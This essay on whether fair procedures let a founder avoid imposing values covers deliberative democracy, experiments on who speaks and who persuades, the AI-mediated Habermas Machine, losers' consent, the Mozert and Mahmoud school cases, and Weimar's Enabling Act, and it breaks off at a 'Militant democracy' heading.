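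Joshua Cohen, who later argued against Hampshire that procedure and substance are inseparable, described an ideal procedure for discussion in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989). Peter's *Deliberative Democracy* quotes his definition of a democratic association as one that justifies its terms "through public argument and reasoning among equal citizens". In Cohen's ideal procedure, no prior authority dictates the result, and participants must give reasons for their proposals. They all have the same right to make and criticise proposals, and their wealth and power outside the discussion do not affect their chances of contributing. They look for a result that each can accept for good reasons, and they vote by majority if they cannot find one.

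On this account, agreement can bind people who began with different values because each has been given reasons they can recognise. A proposal that rests only on one side's creed should drop out, as under Rawls's duty of public reason. Someone who loses the final vote has at least had an equal chance to persuade the others, though losers may not be satisfied with this.

Cohen also expects deliberation to shape citizens' identities and interests, because people who have to justify a demand to others may stop wanting what they cannot justify. A founder who relies on deliberation therefore uses a procedure that changes what people value. He may think they will change for the better, but he can't claim to have left their conceptions of the good alone.

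People also disagree about what a fair discussion requires. Boston Review gives the example of laws against racist abuse. Some people think such laws are necessary for everyone to take part as equals, while others think they violate the freedom that democratic debate requires. Habermas would have citizens settle the question in a proper debate, but they cannot tell whether their debate was proper until they have settled the question. He accepts this circularity and thinks of a constitution as a project that citizens keep revising. This is a reasonable way to live with the problem, but the first debate still takes place under rules that somebody chose.

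Economic conditions outside the discussion can also favour some participants. Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009) describes firms that can move their investment elsewhere at almost no cost. These firms are unlikely to accept the result of a discussion with workers about labour standards, because they can leave if they lose the argument. Anyone who wants firms to accept the result must first make it harder for them to leave, which is already a decision about economic policy.

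### The engineer and the farmer

Iris Marion Young and Lynn Sanders objected in the 1990s that deliberation favours people who are already used to being heard. At a meeting about the dam, an engineer might calmly present 40 years of figures on the river's flow. A farmer might describe the summer her well ran dry, and start to cry. Young argued that the norms of deliberation favour the engineer's way of speaking, because calm speech counts as more reasonable than emotional speech, and general claims count as more relevant than stories. *Deliberation & the Challenge of Inequality* (Siu, 2017) also reports her point that most discussions value assertive speech above tentative or conciliatory speech, which favours men. All this can happen without anyone breaking Cohen's rules, because the farmer has the same right to speak as the engineer even if the audience gives less weight to what she says.

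Sanders added that people of higher status speak more and persuade more. Studies of juries support her. According to Siu's summary, men, richer jurors and more educated jurors participated more in the discussion, and the foreperson was almost always a man. Sanders proposed that people begin by giving testimony, telling their own stories without having to look for common ground.

Deliberative democrats have mostly responded by widening what counts as a reason. John Dryzek, for example, would admit stories and rhetoric as long as they coerce nobody and connect a particular case to a general point. The farmer's story easily passes this test, since other wells could run dry. The test is harder to pass for someone who wants to protect a place that is holy only to her own people, because she may have no general point to make.

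Chantal Mouffe thought no such reform would be enough. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), she argued that every consensus reflects the power of those who brought it about and leaves someone out. If deliberators describe their result as what reasonable people agree on, anyone who still disagrees looks unreasonable, and the exclusion becomes hard to see. She wanted opponents to treat each other as legitimate adversaries and to stop expecting agreement. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson's definition of deliberative democracy partly meets this objection, because it includes decisions that bind everyone for now but remain open to challenge. Mouffe's own politics also excludes some people, since her adversaries must share a commitment to liberty and equality. Her argument therefore gives deliberators more reason to say openly whom their procedure leaves out than to give up deliberation.

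### Who does the talking?

Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, tested the claim about status by putting 470 people into 94 groups of five. They randomly varied the number of women in each group, from none to five, and whether the group decided by majority or unanimity. Each group had to agree on the most just way to share out money that its members would later earn. Members did not yet know that the work would be correcting spelling mistakes, so, like the parties behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, they could not tell which rule would favour them. The groups talked for 25 minutes on average, and the researchers recorded each person on a separate track. An equal share of the conversation would be 20% per person.

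| Women in the group | Majority rule: average man | Majority rule: average woman | Unanimity: average man | Unanimity: average woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8% | 13.0% | 20.5% | 17.9% |
| 2 | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.6% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 25.5% | 16.3% | 24.0% | 17.3% |
| 4 | 18.3% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

The average man spoke significantly more than the average woman in five of these eight conditions, and women did not speak significantly more than men in any of them. A lone woman took up 13% of the conversation under majority rule and about 18% under unanimity, when the others needed her vote. But unanimity also helped lone men, who took up 29%.

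Afterwards each member named the most influential person in the group. In groups with one or two women, a woman came first 13% of the time under majority rule. If every member had been equally likely to come first, and ignoring ties, the figure would have been about 29%. Under unanimity, a woman came first in 25% of such groups, close to an equal chance. When women outnumbered men, a woman came first in 73% of majority-rule groups, about what equal chances would give, but in only 53% of unanimity groups. Each percentage comes from 15 to 17 groups, so a few different results would change it considerably. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, trace part of the effect to interruptions. When women were few under majority rule, the interruptions they received were negative on balance, and both they and others saw them as less influential.

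Neither agreement with the majority nor different views about redistribution explains why the women spoke less, since the pattern remained when the researchers took both into account. However, all the participants were non-Hispanic whites, and no moderator led the discussions. Karpowitz and colleagues measured who spoke and who seemed influential, not whose preferences won. Their experiment is good evidence that a discussion can favour some speakers even when everyone has the same formal rights, but it does not show whether the groups would have reached different conclusions if women had spoken more.

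They advise using unanimity where women are few and majority rule where women are a large majority. For a founder, unanimity shares the drawback of a supermajority rule, but more severely, since a single member could block any change to the existing law. He may have to choose between giving people a more equal voice and giving the options a more equal chance.

Siu studied speech and conclusions in five American Deliberative Polls, which bring a random sample of citizens together to discuss an issue in small moderated groups. Among 1,474 participants in 99 groups, men and women did not differ significantly in how long they spoke or how many words they used. In the poll on health care and education, nonwhite participants spoke for 20 minutes on average and white participants for 13. Opinions did not move consistently towards those of the privileged. On average, 51.5% of groups moved towards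 the average male opinion, 48.4% towards the average white opinion and 54.2% towards the average opinion of college graduates.

Siu works at the Stanford centre that developed these polls. Her measure also counts only the direction of a shift, so a tiny move away from male opinion counts as much as a large move towards it. Still, the contrast with the findings of Karpowitz and colleagues is encouraging. Four of the five polls took place online, with software that let people queue to speak and let a moderator mute them, and the groups did not have to reach a decision. Good design seems able to prevent much of the inequality that Sanders feared, though partly by giving a moderator power over who speaks.

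### America in One Room

A group can also go wrong when everyone speaks equally. Sunstein (2009) describes French citizens who liked their president and mildly distrusted American foreign aid. After talking, they liked him more and distrusted the United States much more. Sunstein gives two explanations for such results. People in a group that leans one way mostly hear arguments for that side, and they adjust their opinions to fit in with those around them.

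The Deliberative Poll is designed to prevent both. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes one such poll, "America in One Room", for which the researchers brought 526 registered American voters to a Dallas hotel for a long weekend in September 2019. A control group of 844 answered the same questions at home. Participants read arguments for and against 47 policy proposals, discussed them in groups of about 13 and questioned experts who disagreed with each other. They gave their final opinions in confidential questionnaires and never voted in public.

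On the 26 proposals that most divided the parties, Republicans and Democrats usually moved closer together, but often because both moved in the same direction or only one moved. Republican support for taking fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, while Democratic opposition rose from 58% to 75%. Democratic support for a $15 minimum wage fell from 82% to 59%, while Republican opposition rose from 63% to 71%. The control group hardly changed.

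In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined the answers into a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Issue | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
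| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Participants moved left on four issues and right on the economy, which is some evidence against a general partisan slant. By the following July, most of this movement had disappeared, and the rest was no longer distinguishable from changes in the control group.

Yet a year after the weekend, 59.5% of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, a gap of 28 points, compared with less than four in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues think the weekend awakened participants as citizens, so that they followed the campaign more closely and voted more in line with their policy views. This may be partly right, but the raw gap overstates the effect. Before they arrived, participants were already 0.33 points more liberal on the scale than the control group, a bigger difference than the 0.27 points they moved over the weekend.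 They were also more likely to have a degree. The researchers tried to allow for such differences by predicting each participant's vote from their starting opinions and background, and found that people near the middle of the scale favoured Biden more than predicted.

### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) used a set of language models, which they called the Habermas Machine, to run discussions in which people never speak to each other and so cannot interrupt. Each member of a group of about five privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts many statements that the group might accept, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predictions to simulate an election, under a voting rule that prevents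 near-identical statements from splitting the vote. Members then privately rank the leading statements and criticise the winner, and the system writes new versions for them to rank.

More than 5,700 people in Britain took part in the experiments. In one experiment, one member of each of 75 groups acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the statement the others liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were amateurs, so the result does not show that the machine would beat a professional. In another experiment, the share of groups whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. People who only read and rated each other's opinions did not converge.

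The machine was trained to produce statements that people would endorse. This is roughly what Mouffe would worry about, because a statement can win broad support by leaving out whatever divides people. Tessler and colleagues measured how much weight the statements gave to minority opinions. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% after the round of criticism. Opinion still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, with majorities growing in roughly 30% of rounds and minorities in 20 to 26%. Outside raters found that the machine's statements and the human mediators' statements did not differ in whether they included the minority's view.

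The researchers then ran an online assembly with 200 people representative of the British population. Several groups discussed each question separately, and on some questions their views shifted in the same direction. Support for having fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country from 39% to 51%, and for encouraging national pride from 42% to 57%. Opinion on Brexit did not change.

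Tessler and colleagues tested whether the machine had swayed people by measuring how often its statements fell on the "agree" side of a group's middle opinion. Groups that saw more such statements were not significantly more likely to move toward agreement. The test is useful but weak, because it depends on software that places a text on a line from "disagree" to "agree". The software's placement of participants' own opinions matched their ratings only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.64. The test also cannot detect when a statement in the middle of the line leaves out one side's best argument. The machine ran on Chinchilla, a language model now several generations old, so anyone using a newer model would have to repeat the test.

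Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* notes that, despite speculation and demonstrations, relatively little research has measured whether AI mediation tools work. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation. Tessler and colleagues concede that people who write to a machine in private miss the chance to get to know each other. This could matter a good deal. After the weekend in Dallas, Democrats rated Republicans 13 points higher on a 100-point warmth scale, and Republicans rated Democrats 14 points higher, although these feelings faded too.

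### Telling bias from learning

When a whole group's opinions shift in one direction, its members may have learned something, or the organisers may have pushed them. We cannot tell which from the shift alone, or from its later fading. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the fading to participants forgetting what they learned and going back to their usual friends and news sources. This is plausible, but people who had given in to pressure would also change back once they got home.

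Marina Lindell cites studies in which people who knew less at the start changed their opinions more. This is consistent with learning, although people who know little may also be easier to lead. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) provides better evidence of learning because it links changes of opinion to the selective uptake of well-reasoned arguments. It also found that different notions of argument quality related differently to the outcome, so researchers have to define a good argument before running the test. Young would ask whether that definition includes the farmer's story.

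A more direct test would vary the organisers. Suppose 40 mixed groups of townspeople and farmers discuss the dam. Engineers write the briefing booklet for half the groups and farmers for the other half, and each side corrects the other's factual errors. About 34% of people support the dam beforehand. If support falls to 25% whichever booklet people read, the choice of author probably did not cause the fall. If it falls to 25% with the farmers' booklet and rises to 45% with the engineers', the author matters more than the discussion. Researchers could test moderators, or AI mediators from different companies, in the same way. America in One Room gave everyone the same briefing, so it cannot separate the effect of the briefing from the effect of thinking about the issue.

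The organisers had experts with opposing views and an advisory committee check the briefing, and they told moderators to hide their opinions. More than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. This suggests that moderators rarely argued for a side, but participants are less likely to notice a moderator who lets a promising argument drop. If the sessions were recorded, supporters of each side could read the transcripts and mark where a moderator moved on too soon.

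Having rival experts check a briefing prevents a slant only if at least one of them would object to it. If Lincoln and Douglas had jointly approved a briefing on slavery for the voters of Illinois in 1858, each would have made sure it stated his own case fairly. Neither would have complained if it left out the case for letting black people vote, since both opposed letting them vote.

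## Do the losers accept an even-handed procedure?

Suppose the town hears rival experts, reads a balanced briefing and gives everyone an equal turn to speak, and the 450 townspeople who oppose the dam still lose the vote. Those who favour steering by procedure expect most of the 450 to tolerate the result, because they believe people fight values imposed on them but accept losing under rules they consider fair. If that belief is false, a procedure may provoke as much backlash as imposing values would.

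### Evidence that fair treatment helps

In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker ran experiments comparing two kinds of trial. In one, each side presented its own evidence, and in the other, an investigator working for the judge gathered it. Participants generally thought the first kind fairer, even when they lost. Thibaut and Walker proposed that people want control over the evidence because it gives them a better chance of a fair result.

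People seem to value a hearing for its own sake, not only for the chance to change the outcome. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, some students could comment on a work target only after the experimenter had fixed it. They rated the procedure as fairer than students with no say did, though less fair than students who spoke beforehand did. Valuing a hearing in this way helps people who run sham hearings as well as those who run honest ones.

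For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about the police and the courts, and spoke to 804 of them again a year later. Residents who thought officials had treated them fairly were more likely to see the law as legitimate, and those who saw it as legitimate were more likely to say they obeyed it. But people who already trust the police may also remember their treatment as fairer.

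A trial in Queensland, Australia, avoided this problem by assigning the treatment at random. At 30 roadside breath-testing operations, officers followed their usual routine. At 30 others, they used a script that explained the test, invited drivers' views and thanked them. Drivers who heard the script were more satisfied by 0.18 standard deviations. This means the average driver who heard it was more satisfied than about 57% of those who got the usual routine, compared with 50% if the script had no effect. The script made even less difference to whether drivers said they had complied (0.07 standard deviations). These results come from a questionnaire that most drivers never returned. When researchers repeated the trial in Scotland, the script did not help and seems to have left drivers slightly less satisfied.

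A breath test takes a few minutes and most drivers pass it, so these trials provide little evidence about people who lose something important. In experiments on political decisions that Peter Esaiasson and colleagues published in 2019, a fairer procedure made people more willing to accept a decision, but getting the decision they wanted increased their acceptance far more.

Fair procedures can also make losing more painful. Studies of employees have found that a bad result under a fair procedure does less damage to their commitment to the organisation but more to their opinion of themselves. Someone who misses out on a promotion under a fair rule has nobody else to blame. If a religious minority keeps losing fair votes, its members may similarly have to choose between thinking less of their way of life and thinking less of the rules.

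### Losers' consent after elections

Political scientists call the willingness to accept defeat at the polls "losers' consent". In 1997 Christopher Anderson and Christine Guillory compared voters in 11 European democracies. People who had voted for losing parties were less satisfied with democracy than those who had voted for winning ones, but the gap was smaller in countries whose institutions gave losing parties a share of power. This may be because losers respect inclusive rules, or only because they lose less under them.

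Losers can also hope to win next time. A party that loses in November can start preparing for an election four years later, and its supporters have a reason to keep the rules intact until then. A vote that settles something permanently gives the losers no such reason.

American voters' opinions of their elections suggest how much people's judgment of the rules can depend on the result. According to the Pew Research Center, 21% of Donald Trump's voters thought the 2020 election, which he lost, had been run well. In 2024, when he won, 93% of his voters did. Among voters for the Democratic candidate, the share fell from 94% to 84%. Some states changed their voting rules between the two elections, but not nearly enough to explain the 72-point rise among Trump's voters.

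The Democrats' much smaller change is the more hopeful result, because most of them still thought the 2024 election had been run well even though they lost. Trump had told his supporters that the 2020 election was stolen, whereas Kamala Harris conceded in 2024. Losers' consent therefore depends partly on what the losing leaders tell their supporters, and a founder cannot write that into a constitution.

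### When people think only one outcome is right

People hold a view as a moral conviction when they see the issue as a matter of right and wrong, not just preference. In *The Psychology of Moral Conviction*, Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021) report that people experience such views as universally and objectively true and are comparatively hard to sway through authority or peer pressure. Moral convictions are distinct from religious beliefs and from views that people merely hold strongly. An atheist, for example, can have a moral conviction about abortion.

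In one pair of experiments, people read newspaper accounts of a murder case. Some learned that the defendant was guilty, some learned that he was innocent, and some could not tell. Readers who believed he was guilty thought his death was equally fair whether a court ordered it or a vigilante killed him, and those who believed he was innocent thought it was equally unfair either way. Only readers who were unsure of his guilt cared whether the procedure had been proper.

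These results fit Rawls's account of a criminal trial as imperfect procedural justice. People need a trial because they do not know who is guilty, so a reader who already knows can judge the verdict directly. But the experimenters told their readers the truth, while people with moral convictions outside the laboratory only think they know it. Two people who are equally certain about abortion can hold opposite views, and each may think the procedure has failed if the other wins.

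Skitka, Bauman and Mullen reviewed this and later research in *Morality and justice* (2008). They concluded that when people have strong moral convictions, fair treatment does less to win their acceptance than a result they consider right. They also found that people later judge an authority's legitimacy partly by whether it reached that result. An assembly can therefore lose authority with each decision that some citizens find morally wrong, even if it always follows its own rules.

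Anger seems to be one reason people reject decisions that go against their moral convictions. Mullen and Nadler (2008) had participants read about a trial whose outcome supported a moral conviction of theirs, opposed it or had nothing to do with it. Those who read about an opposing outcome were angrier, less willing to accept the verdict and more likely to keep a borrowed pen than those who read about a supporting one. Keeping a pen is a minor offence, but it suggests that resentment of one decision can weaken people's respect for unrelated rules.

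In 2008 Tyler and Jaime Napier re-examined the evidence and disputed how far the finding went, arguing that people with strong convictions still care about procedures. Skitka's side answered that it depends on when researchers ask. What people thought of the procedure before a decision had little or no effect on whether they accepted the decision. Opinions collected afterwards are harder to interpret, because someone angry about a verdict is likely to call the trial unfair. The earlier measurements therefore seem to deserve more weight. They are also closer to what a founder needs to know, since he must choose a procedure before anyone has lost under it.

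The two lines of research are compatible if most people have no strong convictions on most issues. Suppose that 350 of the dam's 450 opponents dislike its cost and the other 100 think the river is holy. A fair hearing raises acceptance among the 350 from 40% to 70%, but acceptance among the 100 stays at 10%. Overall acceptance rises from 33% to 57%, but 195 people still reject the decision. Of these, the 90 who think the river is holy are the most likely to sabotage the dam.

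### Mozert and the reading books

Schools are a harder test of the claim about losers than a dam is, because the losers may see the teaching itself as a threat to their children's faith. In 1983 the school board of Hawkins County, Tennessee, adopted a new series of reading textbooks for grades one to eight. According to the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *Mozert v. Hawkins County Board of Education* (1987), the county taught "critical reading", in which pupils evaluate and contrast the ideas they read about.

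Vicki Frost, a born-again Christian, found a story about telepathy in her daughter's sixth-grade reader. The principal agreed to let children whose parents objected leave the classroom and work from older textbooks. In November the school board voted unanimously to end all such arrangements. Schools suspended several children for refusing to read the new books, and seven families sued.

Frost testified that she had spent more than 200 hours on the series and found 17 categories of offensive material, including evolution, pacifism and magic. She objected, for example, to a passage that said Leonardo da Vinci's creative mind "came closest to the divine touch". She was willing for her children to learn about other religions, but if a lesson covered one in detail, or presented a philosophy that deeply undermined her beliefs, she wanted the teacher to tell them it was wrong. Adding more Christian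 stories would not have satisfied her, because she objected to a school presenting several views without saying which was true.

In 1986 the trial judge, Thomas Hull, ruled that the board had made the families choose between their beliefs and a free public education. He ordered the schools to excuse the children from reading class so they could learn reading at home, and awarded the families $51,531. The appeals court reversed his decision. It held that exposing pupils to ideas they find offensive does not burden their religion unless the school also compels them to affirm or deny a belief, or to do something their religion forbids. No pupil or teacher had testified to any such compulsion.

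The two sides had also made opposite predictions about backlash. Lawyers for the state and the board warned that alternative textbooks would "create chaos in the classroom", while the families expected a ruling in their favour to bring peace (Education Week, 1986). By then most of the children had left for home schooling, religious schools or other counties. One came back because his family could not afford an alternative, so his return does not show acceptance.

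### Mahmoud and the storybooks

The school board of Montgomery County, Maryland, introduced storybooks with gay and transgender characters in the 2022–23 school year. In one, a prince marries a knight, and in another, a girl worries that her favourite uncle will have less time for her once he marries his boyfriend. At first the schools told parents when teachers would use the books and excused children whose parents objected. In March 2023 the board decided to end both the notices and the opt-outs. An official said that the growing number of opt-out requests was disrupting classes, and that pupils might feel stigmatised when classmates left the room.

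More than 1,000 parents signed a petition to bring the exemptions back, and a group of Muslim, Catholic and Orthodox parents sued. They lost in two lower courts. In June 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Mahmoud v. Taylor* that the parents were entitled to advance notice and exemptions while the case continued.

Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that a government burdens parents' religious exercise when it makes their children attend instruction that poses "a very real threat of undermining" the family's beliefs. He took the phrase from *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which the Court had excused Amish children from high school. Calling the lessons "exposure" did not settle the matter. Because the burden was the same kind as in *Yoder*, the board had to show that it needed the rule to serve a compelling interest, even if the rule was neutral and applied to everyone.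 It could not show this, because it let pupils out of other lessons, such as sex education.

The majority also denied that the lessons were even-handed. When choosing the books, the county had asked whether each one reinforced or disrupted "heteronormativity", the assumption that heterosexuality is normal. Its guidance suggested that if a pupil said someone born a girl could not be a boy, the teacher should call the comment hurtful.

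Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by two colleagues, replied that the Court had never treated mere exposure to an idea as a burden on religion. In her view, the Amish won because the law forced them to do something their religion forbade. She pointed out that the comment the guidance called "hurtful" began with "That's weird." If a child said being gay was wrong in her religion, the guidance suggested replying, "I understand that is what you believe, but not everyone believes that."

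Sotomayor also predicted chaos in schools. The country has more than 370 religious groups, and a teacher cannot predict which lessons will offend which of them. She cited the objections in *Mozert* to biographies of women with achievements outside the home, and expected some schools to drop any material that might lead to a lawsuit. She thought local democracy had been working, since voters had removed three of the board's seven members and the county had withdrawn two of the seven books the parents originally objected to. The parents had apparently never used the county's appeal procedure.

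Alito answered that hundreds of parents had pleaded with the board, and that the Bill of Rights exists for people who cannot get what they need from elected officials. In effect, he was letting the parents appeal to a higher procedure than the fair one Sotomayor was asking them to accept. The county settled in February 2026, agreeing to pay the parents $1.5 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Maryland County Will Pay $1.5 Million to End LGBTQ+ Books Case* (2026). K-12 Dive reports that the county must also give notice of lessons on family life and sexuality and let parents withdraw their children, under continuing court supervision.

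*Mahmoud* does not clearly settle what would happen to Frost today. Under the majority's test, courts consider whether a school presents its material in a neutral manner, but Frost objected to the neutral manner itself. The Maryland guidance raises the same difficulty, since it advised teachers to tell worried parents that the lessons were meant to show "that there is no one 'right' or 'normal' way to be". The county meant this to reassure them, but a parent who believes that God has ordained a right way to live would hear it as a rival doctrine.

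### Macedo and Stolzenberg on exposure

The political theorist Stephen Macedo thinks the appeals court was right about Hawkins County. He argued in a 1995 article, subtitled "The Case of God v. John Rawls?", that a liberal democracy needs citizens who can cooperate with people of other faiths, and that it cannot assume families will raise such citizens. Schools may therefore teach toleration and critical thinking for civic reasons, without taking a position on which religion is true. Macedo admits that this makes some faiths harder to pass on. He defends the reasons for the policy without promising that its effects will be neutral. He would let schools make exceptions when prudent, but he denies that parents like Frost have a right to them.

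In *He Drew a Circle That Shut Me Out*, Stolzenberg (1993) argues that judges misunderstood the parents' complaint. The judges looked for evidence that a school had made a child say or do something against her religion, whereas the parents feared that the school would change what she believed. The usual defence of exposing children to other views is that it leaves them free to choose their own way of life, but these parents see that freedom as the injury. A girl who has learned to see her parents' faith as one option among several no longer holds it as they do, even if she chooses it.

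Stolzenberg distinguishes a person's interest in keeping her own beliefs from a parent's interest in passing them on. The textbooks threatened only Frost's interest in passing on her beliefs, since she remained free to believe whatever she liked. The distinction makes the parents' complaint clearer but may weaken it, because the daughter has interests of her own. Macedo can say that a child who never learns to consider another view has lost something, even if her parents think she is better off.

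Both arguments assume that schools change what pupils believe. The legal scholar Tyll van Geel, whom Stolzenberg discusses, cited evidence that schools have little effect on political beliefs. If the same is true of religious beliefs, parents have less reason to worry and Macedo's civic lessons are less useful. Stolzenberg replies that whether researchers find an effect depends on what they look for. Schools clearly fail to give every pupil an unshakeable attachment to democracy, but they may still make liberal values somewhat more common. Even a small effect could harm a faith with few members if it is repeated in each generation.

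Danny Boggs, one of the three appeals judges in *Mozert*, agreed with the result but wrote of "a profound sense of sadness". He quoted a poem in which a man draws a circle to shut out a heretic, who then draws a larger one that takes the man in. Boggs thought that excusing the children from reading class would have been the larger circle. Stolzenberg observes that the school board could say the same of having every child read the same books. Excusing the children keeps them in the school but may shut them out of the wider society, while including them in the class may draw them away from their parents.

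Macedo has the better argument about what a school may do, at least with older pupils, because the alternative gives each family a veto over what its children can ever consider. But his argument is unlikely to reconcile the losers to the policy. Parents would have to accept the value of living with people who disagree as a reason to risk what they regard as their children's salvation. Skitka's research suggests that they will judge the policy by that risk rather than by how fairly the board adopted it.

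### When the fight moves to the procedure

In both counties, parents went to court after the board ended exemptions that schools had already granted. Uddin, in *When inclusion becomes compulsion*, concludes that notice and exemptions are "how pluralism works in practice". The two cases give her some support, but they are a biased sample. If exemptions prevented disputes in other counties, nobody there would have had a reason to sue, and if exemptions failed because teachers could not manage them, that might never have reached a court either. Montgomery County did complain of growing numbers of requests, so the board's warning in Tennessee had some basis.

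The Maryland dispute also shows how a quarrel over values can become a quarrel over procedure. The parents first asked individual schools to excuse their children. When the board removed that option, they asked it to restore the old rule, and when it refused, they asked judges to overrule it. By the end, the two sides were arguing over both the books and who should decide what children read. If the parents thought the board's decision endangered their children's faith and another authority might reverse it, they had no reason to accept it as final.

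Fair procedures are most likely to reduce backlash when the losers are unsure of the right answer, or when they regard the issue as a matter of taste or money. They also help when losers keep a share of power or can expect another chance. When people think only one answer is morally acceptable, an exemption may reduce backlash more than a better hearing, because it spares them the outcome they object to.

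Exemptions work only when the objectors mainly want to be left alone. A parent who objects to a lesson can take her son out of it while other children stay. But an opponent of slavery gains nothing from permission not to own slaves, and someone who believes that abortion kills a person will not be satisfied with being allowed to refuse an abortion. A decision about humanity's whole future may leave objectors with nowhere to withdraw to, which makes the philosopher Eric Schliesser's prediction that people will resist longtermism somewhat more plausible.

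A founder could instead make decisions easy to reverse, so that losers have a reason to wait for the next vote. But if every decision were easy to reverse, opponents of toleration could keep trying until they repealed it. If he protects toleration from repeal, they have the same reason to attack the constitution that dissenters would have if it imposed a creed.

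## Can an open procedure be captured?

Opponents of toleration who keep trying to repeal it may need to win only once. If a majority may change the rules, a group can take office fairly and then rewrite them to keep everyone else out. A group can also capture a procedure by controlling the people who run it, such as police, judges and vote counters. Armed Missourians did this in Kansas by threatening the election judges. A group can also exploit vague terms. A constitution that promises full rights to every "reasonable" party gives a great deal of power to whoever decides which parties are reasonable.

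The Nazis used all three methods against the Weimar Republic, the democracy that Germany founded after the First World War.

### Kelsen and Schmitt on an open constitution

Article 76 of the Weimar constitution let the Reichstag, the lower house, amend any part of the constitution if two-thirds of its members attended, two-thirds of those present voted in favor, and the upper house agreed. Gerhard Anschütz, who wrote the leading legal commentary, held that there was no limit on what an amendment could change, so a large enough majority could lawfully abolish elections. Joseph Goebbels wrote openly in 1928 that the Nazis were entering the Reichstag to take weapons from democracy's own arsenal. Hitler told a court in 1930 that his party would gain power by constitutional means and then give the state the form it wanted.

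The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen thought that democrats had to accept this risk. He believed that nobody can prove political values to be absolutely right, so every opinion must have the same chance of winning followers, including the opinion that democracy should end. In *Defence of Democracy* (1932), he argued that a democracy that uses force to survive against the will of the majority is no longer a democracy. He thought democrats should stay true to their principles even as democracy falls, and hope that the ideal will revive.

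This is consistent, but Kelsen concedes more than his premise requires. Abolishing elections takes the vote away from every later majority, so someone who thinks all opinions deserve an equal chance has a reason to oppose it. Kelsen's argument also applies only if the majority wants to end democracy, and the Nazis never won a majority of the vote in a competitive election. They received 37% in July 1932 and 33% that November.

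Carl Schmitt, a conservative jurist who disliked parliamentary government, attacked the open constitution in *Legality and Legitimacy* (1932). He argued that a system which treats any properly passed law as valid, whatever its content, works only while each party leaves the others an equal chance to win next time. The system can't guarantee this, because a party with a 51% majority can legally ban its rivals and so prevent them from winning power the way it did. Schmitt added that a party gains an advantage from holding office even before it changes any law. Its ministers decide what "public safety" or "emergency" means in a particular case, courts presume that their orders are valid, and people must usually obey while they appeal.

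Schmitt was right about how an open constitution can fail, and his point about vague terms is probably the most useful part of the argument. His remedy, a president with emergency powers to guard the constitution, was much worse. In July 1932 the central government used those powers to remove the Social Democrats who led Prussia, by far the largest German state. Schmitt, who would join the Nazi party in May 1933, defended the removal in court. The removal put the Prussian police under central control six months before Hitler became chancellor.

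### Was the Enabling Act legal?

President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933, in a cabinet where Nazis held only three posts. One of them, Hermann Göring, took over the Prussian interior ministry and enrolled about 50,000 auxiliary policemen, mostly from Nazi paramilitary groups. After a fire gutted the Reichstag on 27 February, Hindenburg signed an emergency decree, officially to prevent communist violence, that suspended freedom of speech and assembly and let the police hold people without charge. The police arrested thousands of communists in the days before the election of 5 March. Even then, the Nazis won only 44% of the vote and needed their nationalist allies to reach 52%.

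On 23 March 1933 Hitler asked the Reichstag to pass the Enabling Act, which let his cabinet make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution. The act passed by 444 votes to 94, with only Social Democrats voting against it. All 81 communist members were absent because they were in custody, in hiding or abroad. Twenty-six Social Democrats were also missing, many for the same reasons. Stormtroopers surrounded the opera house where the Reichstag was meeting and lined its corridors.

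Given how members voted, the arrests did not change the result. If all 647 members had attended and every missing member had voted no, the Act would still have had 69% of the votes. But the arrests had changed what the Catholic Centre Party could achieve by opposing it. If the 72 Centre members present had voted no, the Act would still have passed with 372 of 538 votes (69%). In a full chamber, 372 votes would have been only 57%, and the Act would have failed.

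The Centre and the Social Democrats might still have blocked the Act by staying away, since that would have left 372 members in the hall when the constitution required 432. The government had foreseen this, and earlier that day the Reichstag had changed its rules to count members absent without an excuse as present.

The upper house, which represented the state governments, approved the Act unanimously. By then Hitler's cabinet had put its own commissioners in charge of many of those states. Under the Act, both houses were to remain in existence, but the cabinet abolished the upper house the following year.

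Hartwich (2026) gives the usual short version in *Using Orbán tactics to purge opponents is wrong way to clean up Hungary*, saying that a two-thirds majority could set the Weimar constitution aside and did so in March 1933. This describes the rule correctly but makes Weimar sound like a simple case of winning under the rules and then changing them. By the time of the vote, the Nazis had controlled the Prussian police for seven weeks and had used a public safety decree to lock up their opponents. A founder who learned from Weimar only that majorities need limits would still not know how to stop a government from arresting the minority before a vote.

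### Militant democracy

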